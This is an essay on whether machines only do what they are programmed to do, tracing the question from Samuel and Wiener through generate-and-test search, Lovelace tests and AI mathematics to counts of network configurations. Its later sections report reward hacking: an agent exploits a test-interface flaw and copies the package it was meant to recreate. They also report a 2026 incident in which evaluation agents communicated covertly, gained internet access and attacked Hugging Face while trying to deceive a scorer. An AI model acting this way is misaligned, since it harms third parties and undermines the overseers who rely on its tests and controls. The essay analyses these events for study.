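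In the second method, learning by generalization, the program adjusted the weights by playing against a copy of itself. One version, A, changed its weights after each move, while the other, B, kept the same weights for the whole game. If A won, B took over A's weights. If A failed, the procedure made an arbitrary change to A's weights and the process began again. It was hard to tell from a win which moves deserved the credit. According to UT Austin's notes, the program smoothed the changes to its weights so that a few undeserved rewards or punishments would do little harm.

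Samuel supplied the rules of the game, a sense of direction and a list of features that he described as redundant and incomplete. He did not supply the weights, or know which of them should be positive and which negative. In today's terms, the weights were the program's parameters, and a complete set of their values was a configuration.

Samuel's program played below the championship level that the teaching notes claim for it. In 1959 good amateurs called the version that learned by generalization "tricky but beatable", and it was weak in openings and endings. It could still beat Samuel, and by 1964 it did so consistently. Samuel told Fortune that it used no information or techniques that people could not know. It won because it had a perfect memory and could do in seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years.

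This explains the program's success well, and the same difference in speed kept Samuel from predicting its moves. He could more easily understand what it had learned, because the result was a short list of weights that he could print and read.

### Wiener's case against the claim

Samuel's program also became evidence in a public argument about the danger of machines. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he gave a lecture in Chicago that appeared in the journal Science the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacked the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He said people often concluded from this belief that a machine must always remain subject to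 its makers, who could interfere with it at any time, and so dismissed the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

Wiener therefore saw that people were using the claim that machines cannot originate anything to support the claim that machines always obey, and he rejected both. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them dangerous as well as effective. His evidence was that checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He thought the programs showed originality in their tactics, and even in the weights they gave to different features.

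Wiener was less accurate about chess. He wrote that learning machines played "a fair amateur game", but four years later Burck reported that no chess program could play much better than an advanced novice. Wiener also claimed that the checkers programs "most definitely" escaped the completely effective control of their makers. That is true only if such control includes knowing every move in advance, since Samuel could still stop his program whenever he liked.

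Wiener's argument about time does not depend on these examples. He granted that people may be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build "sooner or later". But they might not understand it in less time than the machine takes to act, or even within any given number of generations. Let u be the time people need to understand what a machine is doing and respond, and let t be the time until the harm is done. If a machine is intelligible in principle, u is finite, but people can prevent the harm only if u is smaller than t. Wiener's example was a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react.

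The argument still works when the machine has an off switch. Wiener compared the makers of a fast machine to patients with ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but cannot stand up because they get no information about the position of their bodies. The makers, too, may be able to stop the machine but not know that they should. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

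The owner in the bottle example does not need to understand the program to notice that his warehouse is full, and a simple limit on stock would have saved him. People often control things they do not understand by watching a few important quantities and stopping the process when one gets too high. This objection weakens Wiener's argument where people know what to watch and the harm builds up slowly. It has less force in his military example, where people may not know what to watch and the harm may come quickly.

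Wiener thought learning machines might one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity first. Its programmers would have to use war games, with rules for scoring a victory. If those rules did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that people who cannot intervene in time must make sure the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire, not "a colorful imitation of it".

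Wiener illustrated this danger with fables about magic that grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards an official from the factory where his son works arrives to say that the son has died in the machinery and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. A machine that did only what people told it to do could still cause this kind of disaster, because the harm comes from carrying out the request literally.

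### Can a machine be both intelligent and subservient?

Wiener also argued that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel. A master wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help him and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener suggested that clever Greek slaves in Rome must often have dominated their less intelligent masters. He thought that as machines became more capable, the dominance Butler had predicted would come nearer.

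Wiener's comparison with Greek slaves does not show that machines would dominate their owners in the same way, because it gives no reason to think that machines would acquire competing aims. A Greek slave had wishes of his own before any Roman bought him, and he used his intelligence to pursue them. But someone could be extremely intelligent and still want only to carry out another person's wishes.

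A more modest version of the argument works even if the slave and master have the same aims. A master who relies on a slave's advice because he cannot judge the matter himself has handed over the decision, whatever the slave wants. His authority means very little unless he sometimes overrules the advice, and when he does, he loses the benefit of the slave's intelligence. The owner of a machine is in a similar position if it makes better decisions than he does and he cannot check them, even if the machine has no wishes. A machine can therefore follow every order while its owner loses effective control, though this does not show that full intelligence and full subservience are strictly incompatible.

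### Samuel's refutation

Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960 (excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that has not been put in, apart from an occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are those the programmer specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified.

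Samuel's checkers program fits his account well, even though it learned to beat him. Suppose it gives up one piece in order to capture two. Samuel did not plan that sacrifice, but he gave the program the aim of winning and the rules for choosing moves, and the sacrifice follows from them. He did not write the weights either, but he wrote the procedure that changed them. However long the program played, its aim was still the one he had given it, to win at checkers.

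Samuel extended this account to much more powerful machines. According to Burck, he expected programs that would modify their own rules and how they modified them, and programs that would tell a machine how to design a more powerful successor. In each case, Samuel insisted, somebody would first have to show the machine how to proceed. His reply to Wiener was therefore that extra layers of learning do not give a machine a will of its own.

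Samuel concluded that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. Some of his colleagues accepted the second option. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer. On their view, having aims with a traceable origin does not distinguish a machine from a person.

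The dilemma also fails to address most of Wiener's argument, which does not depend on machines having a will. Neither the bottle factory nor the car that hits the wall has one. His argument about time and his warning about purposes need only a fast machine that pursues a stated goal. Wiener did invite the misunderstanding by writing about genies, slaves and machines that dominate mankind.

### What the two men disputed

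Samuel's and Wiener's positions are largely compatible. Samuel defended the determination reading and a strict form of the origination reading, which credits the programmer with whatever follows by rule from the instructions. Wiener attacked the foresight reading and the inference that machines are therefore obedient. A machine's output can follow entirely from its instructions and still arrive too quickly for anyone to understand it. They differed over originality: by Samuel's strict standard, even those of his program's weights that he did not know beforehand came from him, while Wiener counted them as original because nobody had chosen them.

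Their disagreement about intentions comes from a similar ambiguity. Samuel traced the machine's apparent intentions to those the programmer had specified, while Wiener worried about the difference between what a programmer specifies and what he wants. The factory's owner did specify the program's aim, and every subsidiary aim follows from it by rule, so Samuel's description is correct, but the owner still doesn't get the profitable bottles he wanted.

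Even after these distinctions, Samuel and Wiener disagree about whether people must understand a machine in order to build it. Samuel thought they must, and that this understanding would keep them in charge. He told Fortune that people must be smarter than the machines to make machines that appear smarter than people. He held that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than the intelligence the machine imitates. Wiener, by contrast, wrote that automatic programming removes from the designer's mind "an effective understanding" of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. This disagreement is about engineering, so no definition of "programmed" can settle it.

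Samuel's own checkers program counts partly against him. He understood its learning procedure well enough to build it, but that did not let him play as well as it did or foresee its moves. But he could still inspect its few weights, so the program was a poor test of whether people can lose all understanding of a machine.

Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception. People might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of them. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because nobody knew enough about the brain's connections to copy them. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

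His estimate assumed that engineers would need to know the connections before they could build such a machine. Later engineers avoided this by training large neural networks instead of copying the brain, and the networks acquired abilities that nobody knew how to write down. This is strong evidence against Samuel's view that people must understand an ability before they can give it to a machine. It doesn't show that such machines have a will, or that people cannot control them.

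Samuel did not change his mind. In comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) accused him of developing an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. Samuel regretted that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were largely unjustified. He preferred what Wiener had written in 1952, that the dangers of the machine came not from an independent will but only from "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought this was still true, and that people who feared automation were blaming the computer for human failings.

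But by 1960 Wiener had not abandoned that view as completely as Samuel suggested. The owner who asks for as many bottles as possible and the general who scores a war game badly both make human mistakes. Wiener added that a fast machine can carry out a mistake before anyone notices it. He and Samuel could therefore agree that people were to blame and still disagree about how dangerous the machines were.

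Rozek wrote in 2014 that users and developers had taken the claim on faith for fifty years, and that learning machines had changed this. He was reporting the views of Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist and entrepreneur at Stanford. Kaplan saw "absolutely no indication" that computers would ever be conscious, but he expected them to learn to manipulate people without consciously intending to. For example, a computer might learn that nagging gets its owner to exercise.

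## How can a program produce something its author did not know or want?

Kaplan's computer could learn to nag without its programmer knowing that nagging works. It could try different messages, record whether its owner exercised, and keep the message that succeeded. Minsky described the general method in *The Puzzle Principle*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), in answer to people who argue that machines can never be creative because they do only what they are programmed to do. He objected that these people assume what they set out to show, that nobody can program a machine to be creative.

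### Generate and test

Minsky's puzzle principle is that a computer can solve any problem by trial and error if its programmer can recognise a solution, even if he has no idea how to reach one. A generator produces every possible arrangement of some materials, one after another, and a test checks whether each one solves the problem. In Minsky's example, a robot has to build a bridge across a stream from boards and nails. The generator is easy to write because the arrangements don't have to make sense. The test checks only whether an arrangement spans the stream.

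"Any problem" is a little too strong, since the generator has to be able to produce the solution. If only a rope bridge would reach the far bank, a robot with boards and nails will never find it. But the principle does mean that a programmer who knows what would count as an answer doesn't need to know the answer itself.

A computer search from 1966 shows the difference. Open Culture (2018) dates the problem to 1769, when the mathematician Leonhard Euler proposed that, for any n greater than 2, it takes at least n nth powers to add up to another nth power. Three cubes can do it, since 3³ + 4³ + 5³ = 6³, but on Euler's conjecture two cubes never can. For fifth powers, the conjecture requires at least five. Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on Sums of Like Powers*, reported that a direct search on a CDC 6600, the most powerful computer of its time, had found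 an exception with only four:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. The paper consists of two sentences and a reference, so it does not describe the program, but the simplest one would only need to list sets of four whole numbers, add up their fifth powers, and check whether the total is itself a fifth power. There are about 18 million such sets of numbers below 144. These instructions do not contain the numbers 27, 84, 110 or 133, or imply that an exception exists. The equation follows from the rules of arithmetic, but nobody had worked it out in almost two hundred years.

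Lander and Parkin also reported that this was the smallest exception. Anyone can check the equation by hand in a few minutes, but checking that it is the smallest exception requires repeating the search. If Euler had been right about fifth powers, the search could never have proved it, however long it ran, because finding no exception so far does not rule out a larger one.

Lander and Parkin were also lucky that the numbers were small. Minsky put the number of ways to join two boards at a thousand, three boards at a million and four at a billion. If each additional board multiplies the total by a thousand, ten boards have 10²⁷ arrangements. A computer that tested a billion every second would take about 30 billion years to test them all.

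Minsky traced the difficulty to the lack of any connection between the generator and the test. The test only passes or fails each attempt, so an arrangement of boards that almost reaches the far bank fails just as a heap of boards does. A practical program needs some measure of progress to identify which attempts are worth developing. Samuel's checkers program measured progress by using its weights to score positions long before the game was over. When training sets such a measure, the programmer supplies neither the answer nor the rules of thumb that lead to it.

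### Open problems in mathematics

By 2026, AI systems with learned guidance were solving open problems in mathematics. Companies usually announced the successes without saying how many attempts had failed, so it was hard to tell how often the systems succeeded. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems, to measure that success rate.

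Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a catalogue of 1,217 mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. For Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, he chose 68 conjectures from the unsolved problems he thought most interesting and difficult. A system had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean serves as Minsky's test because it can verify a correct proof that no person has seen. A language model serves as the generator, but its training makes its arguments more promising than random ones, and it can revise them when a step fails.

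Each model worked without human help or internet access, though it had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the software that tracked spending used about half Astra's real prices. They recalculated the costs afterwards and struck out a third solution because it had cost $405.

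Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Over all attempts it solved five of the 68 conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures produced no solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. Outside solutions do not count towards any model's score, so they do not change the 3 percent.

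The solution that Adamczewski and Bloom struck out is the easiest to explain. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. In 1931, Erdős asked how small the largest member of such a set of n numbers can be. Doubling from 1 gives a largest member of half of 2ⁿ, and the best earlier construction reduced this to about 0.22 of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the fraction could not fall below some fixed number above zero. Astra's proof shows that it can be as small as anyone likes if n is large enough.

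This disproof shows that suitable sets exist without specifying how large n has to be, so unlike Lander and Parkin's, it gives no list of numbers to check by hand. OpenAI's engineers supplied the training, Erdős the question and Lean the test, but as with Lander and Parkin's, nobody supplied the disproof, because nobody had one yet.

The repeated attempts also bear on the foresight reading. Astra disproved another of the conjectures, number 74 in Bloom's catalogue, in all six attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom think, after what they call a superficial examination, that the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments. Someone who had seen the first five attempts could have predicted with some confidence that the sixth would succeed, but not which argument it would use.

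### Halpern's defence of Lovelace

Mark Halpern, a critic of the idea that computers think, would not accept such results as evidence that a machine can originate anything. In a 2020 essay in The American Scholar, he finds two claims in Lovelace's remark that the engine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. The first is that a computer can do only what people know how to tell it to do, and the second is that it can do all of it. Halpern thinks the second claim explains why computers keep achieving things that look like thought. In his view, people have found another procedure worth running each time, and the computer, which he calls an "executor of preserved human thought", contributes only speed and accuracy.

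Halpern considers it a fallacy to credit a machine with intelligence because its output looks intelligent. By the same reasoning, there would have to be an orchestra inside a CD player. He also gives no weight to surprise. An audience is surprised when a magician makes an elephant vanish behind a curtain, but it would also be surprised to find the elephant still there. Because either outcome can surprise the audience, its surprise is poor evidence about what happened behind the curtain.

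Halpern is right about surprise, but the comparison with a CD player does not fit a search. An orchestra played the music before anyone made the disc, whereas nobody knew the equation with 144⁵ before the computer found it. Halpern could correctly reply that Lander and Parkin preserved a method, and that the method was theirs. But on the origination reading, nothing new can come from the machine, and the equation was new.

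With trained systems, it is doubtful whether people supply even the method. Epoch AI's staff knew how to ask for a disproof of Erdős's conjecture, but they could not have prescribed the steps. If "know how to order" means knowing which steps to prescribe, Astra's disproof is a counterexample to the claim that a computer can do only what people know how to order. If it means only knowing how to ask, the claim rules out almost nothing, since people can ask for anything.

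Halpern discusses a network that learns to recognise cats. He admits that nobody knows which feature it uses, and says it might be no more than a particular pixel in the corner of every training picture. He expects that researchers will eventually find out, and that the achievement will then look like ordinary software. This may well happen, but Lovelace's sentence is about what we know how to order a machine to do, and explaining the result afterwards does not show that anyone knew how to order it beforehand.

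### Can a test detect origination?

In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a formal test, named after Lovelace, based on whether a machine's designer can explain its output. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) lists the test's three conditions. The machine must produce an output, and it must do so by a process it can repeat, which excludes a hardware fault. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, must be unable to explain how the machine produced the output.

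Riedl reports the criticism that no machine could pass the test, because anyone with the resources to build the machine could also explain its output, given enough time. The criticism would also apply to a learning system, because its designer could work out what data would have led to the output.

The criticism depends on how much time is sufficient. With unlimited time, the designer can trace any deterministic program step by step, so a machine could pass only if its output did not follow from its program, state and input. That would be an exception to the determination reading. If the designer has only a month, a machine may well pass, but the verdict will depend on how hard he worked and may change when somebody finds the explanation. Good's suggestion that people credit a machine with judgment when they don't follow its logic has the same drawback.

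The test also does not measure novelty. Lander and Parkin could presumably explain exactly how their program worked, so the program would fail the test even though its result was new to mathematics. A program could also produce a worthless result that its designer could not explain.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, shows that people can now use a program to produce a result they cannot fully explain. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof in November 2026 and said he had developed it with the company's model Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, and that two organisations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner,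 noted that no human yet fully understood it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found a chain of mathematical transformations and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge acknowledged that he was not yet an expert on the parts Claude had worked out.

Mathematicians expect to understand the proof in time, and Alpöge intends to write it up properly. But understanding the proof would not settle the Lovelace Test, which is about how the machine arrived at its output. A mathematician might understand why every step is valid and still not know how Claude found the proof.

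Riedl's replacement, the Lovelace 2.0 Test, drops the condition about explanation. A human evaluator chooses a kind of work, such as a story, and sets constraints in ordinary language. In Riedl's example, the evaluator asks for a love story in which aliens kidnap the boy, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee rejects any request that would be unrealistic for an average person to fulfill. The machine passes if the evaluator agrees that the result is the kind of work requested and meets the constraints.

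The test can also produce a score. Each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another in every round until the machine fails, and the score is the average number of rounds passed. If a machine passes three rounds with one evaluator and seven with another, its score is five. (Riedl's formula averages the round in which the machine fails, which would give six.) The test has no pass mark, so the score can be used to compare machines but not to decide whether one is creative.

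In 2014 Riedl wrote that no story generator could pass his test. Chatbots now routinely write stories to this kind of order. This is an advance in ability, but it has little bearing on Lovelace's objection. The evaluator supplies the constraints, nobody judges the work's aesthetic value, and the work only has to meet the standard of an unskilled amateur. The test therefore measures how well a machine carries out an unfamiliar order, which Lovelace never denied a machine could do.

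Open problems are better evidence, because a solution must at least be new. But Adamczewski and Bloom caution that a solution may contain little novelty, since many recombine known techniques and a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. They add that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that Erdős was celebrated as much for his questions as for his theorems. The origination reading is therefore false if it means that no machine can produce a new result. These results do not refute the narrower claim that people still have to choose the questions.

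### Passing the test without serving its purpose

A generate-and-test program accepts whatever passes the test, and the test may not capture what the programmer wanted. The bridge that Minsky's robot builds only has to span the stream. A long enough thin board would pass, but it would break when someone walked on it. The programmer can add a test of strength, but the robot might then build a bridge that is strong enough but too narrow to use.

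Training has the same weakness, because it strengthens whatever raises the score, whether or not anybody wanted it. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known example from about a decade earlier, in which a program that learned to play a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race.

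The same report documents a more elaborate case from OpenAI's recent training. An agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps) had to recreate a software package. It found a previously unknown vulnerability in the interface for testing its work, used it to reach the original package, and copied the original into its submission, which received a high reward. The text the model produced during the task included the question of whether this was allowed, but the model went ahead.

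OpenAI found this single episode in its records rather than in a controlled experiment, so it does not show how common such behaviour is. But OpenAI also found that, over a whole training run, related kinds of cheating, such as searching for hidden files or for the scoring code, became more frequent as training went on and reinforced them. This did not require a programming error. A copied package received the same score as a recreated one, so training rewarded both.

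Designers can sometimes close such gaps. Adamczewski and Bloom expected that a model might try to get a false proof accepted by proving a different statement that resembled the conjecture, redefining a term so that the conjecture became trivially true, or adding the conjecture as an assumption. Their checker rejects all of these. They could be this thorough because a correct formal proof has an exact definition. Designers who want a good bridge or a helpful answer have no such definition to use, so they have to rely on a score that only approximates what they want.

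### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The test's makers had accidentally made some of the tasks impossible.

Many agents kept trying. They found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet, and they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 took part in the attack.

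In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and cited OpenAI's statement that the models were acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". But after reading the agents' messages and recorded reasoning, METR's investigators concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

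The agents already had a way to work out the flags. But they had read a published description of the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got the flags, so they looked for a way to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. According to OpenAI, the agents did this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

METR inferred the agents' motive from an enormous record. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. If they are right, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to satisfy a check that did not exist, so a designer who examined only the real scorer would have found no reward for what they did. In the earlier case, by contrast, copying the package did raise the score.

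A defender of the claim can reply that the agents still did what their training had led them to do. OpenAI's findings support this. Training had reinforced attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems, and OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began when agents generalised from training in which they were allowed to work together. Halpern anticipated this reply in 2020, when he wrote that robots will do exactly what we have told them to do, though "not necessarily what we want them to do".

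The written task, however, gave the agents a different target, and METR found that they joined the attack despite recognising in their reasoning that it was outside the task. If "told" refers to the instructions, nobody told the agents to join the attack. Halpern's sentence is true of them only if people can also tell a machine to do something by rewarding it during training without realising it.

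The defender's reply therefore works only for the determination reading. The intention reading fails because OpenAI wanted to measure its models' abilities, not attack another company. The foresight reading also fails. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the messages were.

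The incident also counts against the obedience reading, though less decisively. OpenAI tightened its access controls in early July, but according to its timeline, agents regained internet access the day it finished. The company could still shut the agents down, and it began stopping the remaining runs on 19 July, eight days after agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers. As in Wiener's argument about fast machines, the ability to switch them off was of little use to Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not learn in time that it needed to.

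## What follows from the number of possible configurations?

OpenAI failed to foresee the attack on Hugging Face partly because people there did not recognise the importance of messages they had already seen. More careful people might have done better. People who argue from the number of configurations, however, claim that no amount of care would be enough, because training could have left the system in any of so many configurations that nobody can tell in advance what it will do. Their numbers are correct, and larger than most people would guess, but the conclusion does not follow from the numbers alone.

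### Counting parameters, states and inputs

Each extra on/off switch doubles the number of configurations, so ten switches have 1,024 and 300 have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so 300 switches have about twenty billion configurations for every atom.

The same calculation works for a neural network. Suppose it has seven billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits (two-valued cells). The parameters then take up 112 billion bits, so the network has 2^(1.12 × 10^11) configurations. Written out, 2^300 has 91 digits and fits on two lines of a page, while the number for the network has about 34 billion digits and would fill about 11 million pages at 3,000 digits a page.

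Turing published a similar count in 1950, but of a different thing, the internal states of the Manchester computer. He put the number at about 2^165,000, or roughly 10^50,000. To explain why it was so large, he compared the machine's store to the paper that a human clerk uses for calculations. A clerk can fill a hundred sheets, each with room for 50 lines of 30 digits, in 10^150,000 different ways, which is about the number of states of three Manchester computers put together.

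| What someone counts | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter settings | Seven billion parameters of 16 bits | about 10^(3.4 × 10^10) |
| Internal states | The Manchester computer in 1950 | about 10^50,000 |
| Possible inputs | 100 items from a vocabulary of 50,000 | about 10^470 |

These counts measure different things. A chatbot's parameters normally stay the same while people use it, so the number of parameter settings is the number of different networks the design allows. The chatbot's internal state includes the text so far, so it changes during a conversation. The number of possible inputs matters most to testers, who would like to know how the finished network responds to every input.

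### Ashby's variety and Bremermann's limit

Ross Ashby, the psychiatrist whom Turing had urged to use the ACE, made counts like these central to cybernetics. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) called the number of possibilities an observer can distinguish "variety". He often measured it in bits, so 300 switches have a variety of 300 bits. When fewer possibilities occur than the parts would allow, he called the difference a constraint. The three lamps of a British traffic light could show eight combinations but show only four.

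Ashby thought that people can predict something only to the extent that it is constrained. If an aircraft could jump from any point in the sky to any other, an anti-aircraft gunner's predictions would be useless. The gunner can aim because an aircraft cannot suddenly change its position, speed or direction, and because each type of aircraft flies in its own way. On this view, a thing with a large number of possibilities can still be predictable, but predicting it requires knowing which possibilities are ruled out.

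In his 1962 conference paper *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann asked how many possibilities a machine could ever examine. He reasoned that a computer has to represent information physically, for instance by energy levels. Einstein's equation E = mc² limits the energy in a machine of a given mass, and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely anyone can measure energy in a given time. Bremermann concluded that no machine or living thing can process more than about 2 × 10^47 bits per second for each gram of its mass. He called this a conjecture, but Principia Cybernetica Web's *Bremermann's Limit* states it as fact.

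A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process about 10^93 bits at this rate. *Transcomputational Problems* (Lipton, 2015) explains the term "transcomputational", which describes problems that need more than that. Even at one bit per configuration, such a computer could not get through all the configurations of much more than 308 switches, according to figures in *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes* (Fischer, 2018). With 300 switches it would use about a five-hundredth of its capacity, and every further switch would double the work.

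Bremermann's limit is therefore a serious obstacle to going through all the configurations one by one, but not to picking one out. Specifying one setting of 300 switches takes 300 bits, and specifying one configuration of the seven-billion-parameter network takes 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone. Ashby worked out the corresponding limit on selection in his journal in 1965. According to the index page *Bremermann's limit* at ashby.info, he judged it physically impossible to select one thing from more than 10^(10^47). The network has far fewer configurations than that.

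Training does not go through all the configurations either. A run of a million steps passes through at most a million and one of them. Bremermann concluded from his limit that researchers should look for refinements and tricks, because faster computers would not be enough. He pointed out that calculus students find the top of a curve by looking for places where the slope is zero rather than by trying every value.

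### Von Foerster's machines

The physicist Heinz von Foerster, who had worked with Ashby at the Biological Computer Laboratory, used small machines to argue that our ignorance of complex systems is "fundamental". In a 1993 lecture, collected in von Foerster (2003), he distinguished non-trivial machines from trivial ones, which always give the same output for the same input. A non-trivial machine has inner states that change as it works, so its output depends on what has happened to it before.

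A machine without memory might accept the letters A, B, C and D and output one of the same four letters in response to each. Its builder can choose any of four outputs for each input, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible machines. Someone who receives one of them can identify it in four trials by entering each letter once.

If the machine also has four inner states, its reply depends on both the input and the current state, so the builder has to fill in a table with 4 × 4 = 16 rows. In each row he chooses one of four replies and one of four next states, which gives him 16 options. He can therefore write 16^16 different tables, or about 1.8 × 10^19. In one of them, the letter A in state 1 produces a B and moves the machine to state 3, where the letter A produces a D. A user who entered A twice, starting in state 1, would get two different replies and might think the machine was broken.

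The same machine can be built from two devices without memory. One works out the reply from the input and the state, and the other works out the next state, which a loop carries back to both. Each device has 4^16 possible tables, so together they have 4^16 × 4^16, which is again 16^16. *Mind and Machine* concludes more generally that something unpredictable can emerge from predictable parts.

Von Foerster recalled that Ashby built a little box with four inputs, four outputs and four inner states, and told his graduate students to work out by the next morning how it behaved. At six o'clock they were still sitting over their tables, "pale and green". Ashby then told them to forget it, because there were 10^126 possibilities. That figure cannot be right for the box von Foerster described, which has 16^16 possible configurations. Von Foerster's own formula gives only about four billion, because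 it counts the possible rules for the output but leaves out those for the next state.

The students could rule out many tables with a single trial. With the machine that has no memory, the first trial eliminates 192 of the 256 possibilities. With Ashby's box, anyone who could open it and set the state would need only sixteen trials, one for each row. Even by the correct count, a computer that ruled out one of the box's possible tables every microsecond would need about 585,000 years to go through them all.

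The students could not see the state, which made their task much harder. Each reply could still give them up to two bits, and the table contains 64 bits, so in principle they needed at least about thirty replies. The number of possible tables does not show that they needed billions of trials. Whether thirty or several hundred would have been enough depends on how the states were connected. If the box could get stuck in one state, for example, the students might never have seen the rest of the table.

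Von Foerster's argument also concerns an observer who has only the closed box. He accepted that a non-trivial machine is "synthetically determined", meaning that someone can build it to a known plan. Ashby had the table, so he could have predicted every reply. The claim that machines do only what they are programmed to do is about people in Ashby's position, so an argument about his students cannot refute it.

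### From size to unpredictability

People seldom spell out the argument from size, but it seems to need these steps:

1. A trained network could have had any one of an astronomical number of configurations.
2. Nobody could ever examine all of them.
3. If nobody can examine all the configurations a system could have had, nobody can tell in advance what it will do.
4. So nobody can tell in advance what a trained network will do.

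The first step is roughly true, though it needs some qualification, and Bremermann's limit supports the second. The third step is false.

An electronic circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers accepts 2^128 possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion pairs a second, a tester would need about 10^22 years to try them all. But anyone who knows how to add can predict what a fault-free circuit will do with any pair. The circuit repeats the same small operation in each of its 64 columns, producing a digit and a carry. Each column's inputs are two binary digits and the carry from the previous column, so there are only eight cases to check per column.

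A supporter of the argument could object that the adder has many inputs but only one configuration. That objection doesn't apply to a memory card. A 14-gigabyte card has exactly as many configurations as the seven-billion-parameter network, since each has 112 billion bits. But if someone stores a photograph on the card and later retrieves it, they will get the same photograph. Even if a machine fills the card with random digits that nobody chose, anyone who reads the digits can predict perfectly what the card will return.

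A gas is a different kind of example, because nobody can read off its configuration. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules. Yet we can predict that slowly squeezing the air into half the space at the same temperature will double its pressure. The large number of molecules helps, because the effects of single molecules average out. But this is a prediction about the aggregate, and it depends on nearly all the arrangements of the molecules having the same pressure. That might not hold for neural networks, since training ties the parameters to one another.

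A small system can also be unpredictable. Turing used a small program on the Manchester computer to argue that we cannot conclude that human behaviour follows no laws just because nobody has found them. The program used 1,000 units of storage and, when given a sixteen-figure number, returned another within two seconds. Turing did not believe that anyone could learn enough from the outputs to predict the next one, even in a thousand years. Trying every sixteen-figure number at two seconds each would take more than 600 million years.

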